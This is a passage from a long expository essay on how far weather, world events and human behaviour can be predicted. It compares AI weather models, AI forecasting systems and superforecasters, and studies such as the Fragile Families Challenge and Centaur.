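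The network with less data did better because it didn't predict the fast variables and learned only their average effect. In the fuller network, small errors in the fast variables grew quickly and spread to the slow ones. Both networks started from exact values, so their errors came from imperfect predictions. The true equations would have beaten both from the same starting values. Leaving out detail therefore helps only forecasters who can't track it accurately, but no one can track such detail accurately in the real atmosphere.

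Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which come with four different time steps. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Small errors also grew much faster with 1-hour steps, somewhat as they do in a physical simulation.

The number of forecast steps could also explain this result. A two-day forecast takes two steps with the 24-hour version and 48 with the 1-hour version, and every step adds an error. Kieu had already found with a simpler AI model that predicting the target day in one large step worked better than taking many small ones. The 1-hour version also produced unrealistic weather near the poles and too much variation in small features. In the Lorenz 96 experiment, though, the number of steps doesn't explain everything, because networks trained only on the slow variables largely kept their slow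 error growth even at the shortest step. For Pangu-Weather, the effects of coarse data and repeated errors are harder to separate.

The general idea is older than AI. Many physical weather models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. But a neural network can now learn the average effect of missing details from data, without anyone writing a formula for it. This also helps explain why 40 years of records are enough for AI models. A 1994 estimate put the amount needed for data-driven forecasting at about 10³⁰ years, but it applied only to forecasting by searching for a past day that closely matched today, which needs far more data than a neural network does.

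Leaving out details can also cause problems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that these may matter most for long climate simulations, and ask whether the missing details contribute to the trouble AI models have with some unprecedented events.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim make the boldest claim against the two-week limit. They used GraphCast to forecast the weather from 732 starting times in 2020, two per day, none of them in its training data. They compared each forecast with what had happened, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They first fitted two days of weather, then gradually extended the fit to 14. For 61 of the starting times, they extended it to 32 days, using more precise arithmetic.

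The adjusted starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case, which made the typical error about 63% smaller. In the 32-day group, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and still contained some detectable information at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as forecasters' typical errors in estimating the present state.

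Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the following weeks to choose each starting state, but someone making a real forecast doesn't have that information. They say they have shown only that such starting states exist, and that finding them in real time remains an open question.

Vonich and Hakim also tested whether the adjustments corrected real errors in the starting states or compensated for GraphCast's own faults. More accurate starting states should help other models too. But when they gave the 14-day versions of the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

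The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which could use only part of the adjusted information and needed it on a finer grid. Some of the improvement looks real. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which independent measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5. But applying this average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Most of the gain therefore came from adjustments specific to each case, and nobody knows how much of that gain came from correcting real errors.

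Another concern is that the method exploits quirks of the network, much as a tiny change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjustments form physically sensible patterns and that the error always levels off at a similar minimum. They argue that the simplest explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors affect it less than meteorologists have thought.

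The tent map shows why this conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of good starting states. If a random nudge of up to 0.001 is added at every step, someone who knows the exact starting number but not the nudges will lose track of the sequence after about ten steps, because the effect of the first nudge keeps doubling. But anyone who later has a record of the whole sequence can find a starting number whose undisturbed path stays within 0.001 of it, even for a million steps. They work backward from the last value, and each step back halves the mismatch carried over from the later step, which leaves room for the next nudge. A starting state that reproduces the past very well can therefore exist even when nobody could have predicted the outcome, because the sensitivity that ruins forecasts also makes it easy to steer a model toward a known result.

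Something similar could have happened with GraphCast. If small storms changed the large-scale weather unpredictably during the month, a suitable change to the starting state could have reproduced their effects. The experiment can't distinguish this from a month of real predictability. A convincing test would choose the starting states without using any later weather and then forecast beyond two weeks.

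So far, AI has made forecasts within the two-week limit more accurate, with much less computing power, but it hasn't extended the limit. The single forecasts that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested were useful for a little over nine days. Ensemble averages can keep some skill for about 23 days, but researchers reported this in 2015, before modern AI models existed.

An AGI could probably extend the range of today's forecasts by several days with better measurements and models. Whether it could forecast well beyond two weeks depends on how quickly small errors spread to large weather systems. The evidence comes mainly from physical simulations, because nobody can measure the real atmosphere accurately enough to check. Current AI models can't be used to answer the question either, because their training data leave out most small-scale motion.

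## Forecasting world events: AI systems against the best humans

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather because they know the equations the atmosphere follows. Nobody has such equations for elections, wars or oil prices, so most of the evidence about how predictable these events are comes from the track records of human forecasters. In 2026, AI systems began to match some of the best of these records. This could mean that people and machines are both close to the best forecasts anyone could make, or that the machines have only just caught up and are still improving.

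### Chance and error in the Brier score

Forecasting tests usually ask for the probability of an event, such as a government falling by June. The Brier score, also used for forecasts of record heat, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that, given all the information anyone could obtain, an event has a chance p, and a forecaster says f. The forecaster's expected score is then

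expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero if f equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the same for every forecast. If p is 70%, the best forecast is 70%, which scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no forecaster can expect to do better. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

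The minimum of 0.21 depends on what information forecasters can obtain. Suppose a new kind of poll would raise the chance to 90% in six out of ten such cases and lower it to 40% in the other four. The average chance is still 70%, but the best expected score falls to 0.15. A forecaster with better sources can therefore have a lower minimum than everyone else.

A forecaster's score combines the forecaster's own error with the uncertainty of the events. Since nobody can observe an event's true probability, a mediocre score could come from a poor forecaster or from events that were hard to predict.

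### Two arguments for a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that these events have a high irreducible error and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". In terms of the formula, they think p(1 − p) is large and the best people have already made (f − p)² small.

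Their claim applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, a mismatch between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. A small AI lead would therefore not clearly refute their claim.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in a working paper, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, that some prediction problems will remain beyond any AI. He thinks nobody can collect enough data to predict the outcome in a system whose parts influence one another, such as an economy, an election or two people who might fall in love. He accepts that AI can sometimes forecast more accurately than people, and that the range of probabilities it gives may narrow as it improves, but he holds that for some problems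 the range cannot narrow meaningfully.

Sunstein concedes that an AI might predict even these outcomes if it were to "know everything about everything". The uncertainty he describes is therefore mostly epistemic, and he calls it permanent because the missing data are practically impossible to collect.

Sunstein's argument is about how far the best obtainable forecast falls short of certainty, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is about how far people fall short of that forecast. Sunstein could be right even if AI systems easily beat every human forecaster, so contests between people and AI test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction much more directly than his.

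### ForecastBench and the baseline from 2024

The psychologist Philip Tetlock coined the term "superforecasters" for a small group of people with unusually accurate forecasting records. He is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test.

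ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset questions" from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. "Market questions" come from websites where people bet on events or post forecasts. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. On market questions, this system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

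The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results can't establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because they are also compatible with a modest gap.

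Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI system had an index of 68.8 and the superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special adaptation scored just over 61. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. These values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

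The gap between a score of 68.9 and 100 doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Harford points out that someone could earn 68.9 by saying 68.9% about a list of events that all happened, and concludes that this is a long way from omniscience. But a perfect forecaster would also expect about 68.9 if every event had an 89% chance, since the expected squared error would be 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098.

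Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Earlier research found that teams forecast better than individuals. The AI systems and the humans also answered different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

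The objection is a good one, because matching individuals from 2024 does not show whether an AI system could match a team of superforecasters working normally today. The objection also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams.

Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. A system that copies a price is as accurate as the crowd that set it, but adds no insight. Good Judgment says that nobody has checked whether the top systems do this.

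It also cites a *Financial Times* test of how well an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The system did about as well as the market and reported relying heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s.

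One such success is weak evidence. A forecast of 92% on an event that happens scores 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% scores 0, so the superforecasters gained only 0.0064 by saying 100%. If the cut had not happened, 100% would have scored 1 and 92% about 0.85, so one mistake would cancel the gain from 24 successes. Only a long record could show whether their extra confidence was justified, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer.

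### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Its summer 2026 Metaculus Cup had hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth, and that this was the first time one had won. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

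The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. It also awards the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which helps a program that can recheck every question every day. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares results like these to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

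FutureEval, another Metaculus competition, is a stricter test. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and then compares the probabilities the two teams assigned to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A score of −20 therefore means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

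| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The professionals' lead showed no clear trend until mid-2025 and had almost disappeared by the next comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which implies the interval in the last row. That interval is wider than the one for spring and includes leads of several points for either side, so the summer result doesn't show that the gap shrank further.

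The competition is too small to measure such narrow gaps. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, instead of 99, to confirm a true lead of 1.25 points.

Individual professionals still do well, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. In spring the professional team had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, they tended to win by larger margins. Most bots are much weaker than the ten best. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

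The contest results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitics, since none shows AI systems meaningfully ahead of a strong human team. But the questions also cover business, sport and technology, so they don't test that prediction separately. The results also rule out an older view, held by de Neufville in 2025, that language models lack the judgement to compete at all.

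### When more capable models forecast worse

Language models that match humans on yes-or-no questions can still make large errors of another kind. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested up to 30 models in *Is Capability a Liability?* on quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly reverse, as in epidemics and housing bubbles. They asked the models for a range of values with probabilities instead of a yes or no.

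One experiment tested models on 50 artificial epidemics. Each model saw 60 steps of exponential growth and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. After those 60 steps, a public-health measure ended the growth and the numbers fell. The correlation between the models' rankings in general capability and in forecast quality was −0.62, so more capable models tended to forecast worse. When the growth before a similar drop was linear, the correlation was +0.61.

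The more capable models were better at recognising exponential growth, and they extended it further. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in records of measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962. The correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance was +0.64 two weeks ahead but −0.41 at 20 weeks. Claude Opus 4.6's response on Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

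A Brier score for a single yes-or-no question can miss this kind of error. Suppose the question is whether an epidemic will pass 1,000 cases, and it reaches 2,000. A model that predicts 3,000 cases and one that predicts 3 million will both give a high probability of yes and get almost the same score. When Merrill and colleagues had models forecast events in the strategy game Freeciv, the more capable models did better on the Brier score but worse on a score that covers the whole range of values.

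These errors are not irreducible, because less capable models made smaller ones with the same data. Some are also easy to fix. When the researchers told the models which country and date the COVID-19 case data came from, the more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones. Similar information about hyperinflation made no difference, though the models nearly always recognised the crisis when asked about it directly. On questions like these, at least some AI systems are well short of the best possible accuracy, whatever that is.

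### What parity could mean

If people and AI systems have reached the same limit, better AI models should stop producing better forecasts, and the bots' score against the professionals should stay near zero. If AI is still improving, the bots should soon take a clear lead. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its professionals by mid-2027. The change between spring and summer was too small to favour either explanation.

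However, a score that stays near zero wouldn't prove there is a ceiling. Professional forecasters already use AI for research, so a better model could improve their forecasts as much as the AI's. This would also make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hard to refute, because the trained humans it refers to would rely more and more on AI.

Single questions are more informative. A given body of information supports only one best probability, so two forecasters with the same information who have both reached the ceiling should agree on every question. The bots and the professionals disagreed in spring 2026. The confidence interval implies that their score varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is the difference between giving 50% and giving 60% to something that then happens. At least one team must therefore have had room to improve, by finding more information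 or using it better.

The disagreement alone implies little room for improvement. If two forecasts differ by 10 percentage points, the Brier score of their average is always 0.0025 lower than the average of their Brier scores. That is a small gain when scores are around 0.1.

But humans and AI systems could also be making the same mistakes, which comparing them can't reveal. Progress in AI may be an example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past, which may fail in a field that changes this fast. Some experts reply that even good forecasters should be wrong about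 5% of the things they call 95% likely, and that errors about AI tend to occur together. If the failure is real, human and AI forecasters have agreed with each other without being near the limit of what can be predicted.

De Neufville gives another reason to doubt that AI has reached its limit. Current systems can't read some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. If they match top forecasters despite these faults, fixing them should put the systems ahead. AI systems also do research that few people would have time for. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia, and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this extra research improves the forecasts very little. No published test has measured its effect.

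Practice may help AI systems too, since developers can give a bot only old data, test its forecasts against events that have since happened, change the bot and try again. But chance makes outcomes an unreliable guide to how good a forecast was. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right probability of a six is one in six, but a model that forecasts 100% gets a better score whenever a six comes up. It takes more than 300 similar events to reliably tell a 70% chance from a 75% chance.

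Levy tested how much this noise matters by taking arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a percentage chance. The model received a random 0 or 100 instead of the answer, with that chance of getting 100. In one run the model learned almost as well as it did from the true answers, but in another it did little better than a model with no information about them. Levy had more success training on market prices, which are much less noisy. But training a model to match prices teaches it to imitate the market and doesn't directly reward it for being more accurate than the market.

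#### Longer forecasts

If superforecasters are already as accurate as any forecaster can be, better AI systems should also be unable to beat them on questions about events years away. But if AI systems are still improving, they may give useful forecasts further ahead than people can.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have concluded that this level of reliability was impossible beyond 60 days.

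There is very little evidence about how well AI makes long-range forecasts. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check. Astral Codex Ten suggests this could be tested by removing everything an AI knows about recent events and asking it to forecast them. AI systems may also do worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

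#### Beating the market

Market prices provide another test, because AI systems that can forecast better than the market should make steady profits. If prices already reflect everything anyone can know, no AI system will make money from them for long except by luck.

Some developers of AI forecasting systems have reported trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% on $100,000 there in about three months. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) also describes meeting a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, but notes that this could be luck.

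In a fair game, a gambler with $35 has at most about a one in 55,000 chance of reaching $1.94 million. Luck could still explain the developer's return, because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the best results among a very large number of traders will look extraordinary even if none of them has any skill. A record, announced in advance, of all the trades an AI system makes over several years would be much better evidence of skill.

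Steady profits by an AI system would show that the market's forecasts had been less accurate than they could be. A lack of profits would be less informative, because if several good AI systems trade in the same market, prices will soon reflect their forecasts and none of them will profit, even though the prices have become more accurate than any human forecast.

### Measuring the ceiling directly

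Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to measure the limit of predictive accuracy in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). They predicted how widely links posted on Twitter would spread, using only information available before each post went out. Their best model used detailed data on the content, the user and the success of the user's earlier posts, but it explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. Most of its accuracy came from the user's past success, and details of the content added little.

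Their model could have stopped improving because it had reached the limit of what can be predicted or because it lacked some important fact. To test which was more likely, the researchers simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter, where they could start the same post from the same user many times and see how much the results differed. If all posts were equally contagious, and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious, predictions could be much better than their model's. But if posts differed slightly, or the forecaster's estimates were slightly wrong, the limit was much lower. The researchers concluded that realistic limits were not far from what their model had achieved.

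This is the best kind of evidence for a low ceiling, but its strength depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter. Part of the limit comes from errors in judging how contagious a post is, which a better forecaster might reduce. A current language model can read a post and judge whether it is funny, which the models of 2016 could hardly do.

An earlier experiment repeated a real social process instead of a simulated one. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They split most participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest varied widely. One song of average quality came first in one group and 40th in another, and nobody could have predicted both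 results from knowing only the songs and the kind of audience.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using the game Freeciv to study AI forecasts because, unlike an election, a game can be restarted from the same saved position as often as researchers like. If the Romans win 700 of 1,000 games from one position, their chance of winning from it is close to 70%, and the researchers can calculate how much of a forecaster's Brier score comes from chance and how much from error. This could show how close AI systems come to the best possible accuracy in a simple artificial world, though they might be much closer to it or much further from it when they forecast a real election.

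## How far human behaviour can be predicted

Elections, markets and wars are hard to forecast partly because they depend on what many people decide to do. A forecaster who could predict what individuals will do might predict these events better. The physics of the brain suggests that some details of human behaviour are impossible to predict, but only measurements can show how much those details matter.

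### Chaos in the brain

In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson review the evidence for chaos in the brain, which they think probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even for a superintelligence. Neurons signal to each other with brief spikes of voltage. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for these spikes, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Depending on the conditions, the equations produce a steady voltage, regular spikes or chaos. Real nerve fibres behave similarly, though researchers sometimes had to stimulate them in ways that don't occur in a living animal.

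Small networks of neurons can be chaotic too. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the state of the network doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The retina can switch between order and chaos depending on how fast a light flashes. When the light flashes slowly, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the response becomes chaotic.

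The evidence for chaos in whole brains is much less clear. Scalp electrodes record the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals from a healthy brain are chaos or noise. The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, during which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Chance events among atoms can change what someone does only if they are amplified at every scale from molecules to the whole brain. A stable scale anywhere in between would stop them, just as a computer's memory cell corrects a small drift in voltage. For example, a light-sensitive cell in the human eye responds to a single photon, but the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until about ten have arrived. Nobody knows whether an unbroken chain of amplification exists, but AI Impacts thinks one probably does in some parts of the brain some of the time.

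AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) claims that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. That estimate wrongly uses the time an error takes to double as the prediction horizon, which is the time it takes to become large. If the copy were accurate to one part in a billion, the error would have to double about 30 times to get that large. That would take 0.15 to 0.3 seconds at the rate measured in guinea pigs and 9 to 15 seconds at the rate measured in seizures. Even with this correction, nobody could predict the detailed activity of such a brain a minute ahead.

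### Why people are steadier than their neurons

A forecaster can predict where someone will be at nine o'clock without being able to track their neurons. Someone who walks to the station every morning never takes exactly the same steps, but usually catches the same train. Habit keeps the route much the same, and if a street is closed, the goal of getting to work leads the person to find another way. Social rules have a similar effect, so drivers in Britain keep to the left whatever their mood. Small disturbances in the brain rarely change such behaviour, because habits, goals and rules correct for them.

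Some networks of neurons are also very stable. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) gives the example of the 40,000 neurons that control the heart. They can keep a transplanted heart beating properly for a decade or more, even though the recipient's nervous system usually doesn't connect to them.

Chaotic activity can have predictable statistics, as the weather does. People predict each other without simulating neurons, by imagining themselves in the other person's place and using rules of thumb. AI Impacts suggests that beyond the first second or so, such heuristics may predict behaviour better than a detailed simulation of the brain, just as climate averages predict the weather better than a weather model does beyond its forecasting range. An AGI's heuristics could still be better than ours, since it could learn from the records of far more people than anyone could meet.

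### Six outcomes at age 15

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes how 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, each with a child born around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, children and teachers, tested the children and visited their homes, collecting 12,942 variables for each family up to the child's ninth birthday.

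The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15. They received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers used families from the other half to score the predictions. A score of 0 means that the predictions were no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means that they were perfect. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best score for each outcome:

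| Outcome | Best score (R²) |
|---|---|
| The household's material hardship | 0.23 |
| The child's school grades | 0.19 |
| The child's persistence ("grit") | 0.06 |
| Eviction from the home | 0.05 |
| Job training for the main carer | 0.05 |
| Main carer losing a job | 0.03 |

A score of 0.19 means the typical error for grades was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. The eviction predictions were even less useful. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Giving every family a 6% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.056, and the best team's score would be about 0.054.

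The organisers also made their own predictions with an ordinary regression that used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 teams, many of which used machine learning and thousands of variables, did only slightly better.

For every outcome, even the teams' two most different sets of predictions were also closer to each other than the best set was to the actual results, and the teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families. This suggests that a better algorithm of the same sort wouldn't have helped much. It doesn't show that the outcomes were unpredictable, because all the teams had the same data and could have missed the same things. Sara McLanahan, who led the study that collected the data, told VentureBeat that either luck matters a great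 deal in people's lives or social scientists are missing some important variable.

### Why the error remained

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted.

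Bella had a predicted grade of 3.06 and an actual grade of 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly after the last interviews used for the predictions, her mother had become depressed, and Bella had begun to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade of 3.15 and an actual grade of 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. But during the term for which his grade was predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

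In other cases the important facts existed by age nine, but the data didn't contain them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her a home. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

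Lundberg and colleagues call the error in these cases irreducible because no model could have removed it using the available variables. By this definition, better questions would have reduced some of the "irreducible" error for Lola and Hennessey. Bella's and Charles's cases are harder, because no interview at age nine could have recorded what happened later. But even a sudden death can be partly predictable to someone with the right medical information.

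The rest of the error is learning error, the difference between a model's prediction and the average outcome for children with the same answers. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert reduced the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs of variables, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Collecting more variables reduces the first kind of error but can increase learning error.

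An AGI could have an advantage here because it would start with general knowledge about people instead of learning everything from 2,121 cases. It could also use information that doesn't fit into a survey. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models using essays by British people born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better.

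The interviews don't show how much of the error an AGI could remove. Lundberg and colleagues did not measure how much of the error came from each source. The main interviewer didn't know the child's grades, but the families did, and people can usually find a reason for something that has already happened. Many other children may have lost a parent or had a kind neighbour without any unusual change in their grades. The researchers did not find a small set of missing variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

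### Ten million choices in the laboratory

People's behaviour in psychology experiments is easier to predict than the course of their lives, because the options are known and the outcome follows within seconds. In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model intended to predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words. They built it by further training Llama, Meta's language model, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and tasks in which people learn from rewards.

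Centaur then predicted each choice made by people it hadn't been trained on, after seeing what that person had done earlier in the experiment. It beat the specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. On average it assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a familiar task, and on some kinds of task that weren't in its training data.

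Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and on some of these tasks Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the psychological models did. It was therefore relying at least partly on patterns in the choices, not on understanding the task. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind but matters less for forecasting, as long as the patterns hold. A model that relies on them could still fail in a situation unlike any in its training data.

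### Simulating a thousand people

Centaur learns how people in general behave. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict the behaviour of particular people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and opinions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

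In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, information about one person at a time, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would. The table shows how often different methods gave the same answer to a survey question as the real person.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
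| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| A smaller language model trained on other people's answers, with interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

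Demographic facts about a person barely helped Claude predict that person's answers. Simulations based on these facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. When Claude had the interview and the survey, its simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

The results also suggest that information limits these predictions more than the model's general ability does. Decision trees, a much older method, did as well as Claude once they had other people's answers to learn from. In 2024, the researchers reported that interview-based simulations using the older model GPT-4o were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is 87%, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same questions. More of the same information doesn't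 help much either, since removing a random 80% of each interview reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Predictions were much worse for games played for money, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's predictions were wrong by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information it had. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21. The simulated people acted too much like players who only wanted to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal more about the values people express than about how they act when money is at stake.

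Three of the authors founded a company that develops simulations of this kind. They did so after the first analysis but before the revision.

### What people's own consistency shows

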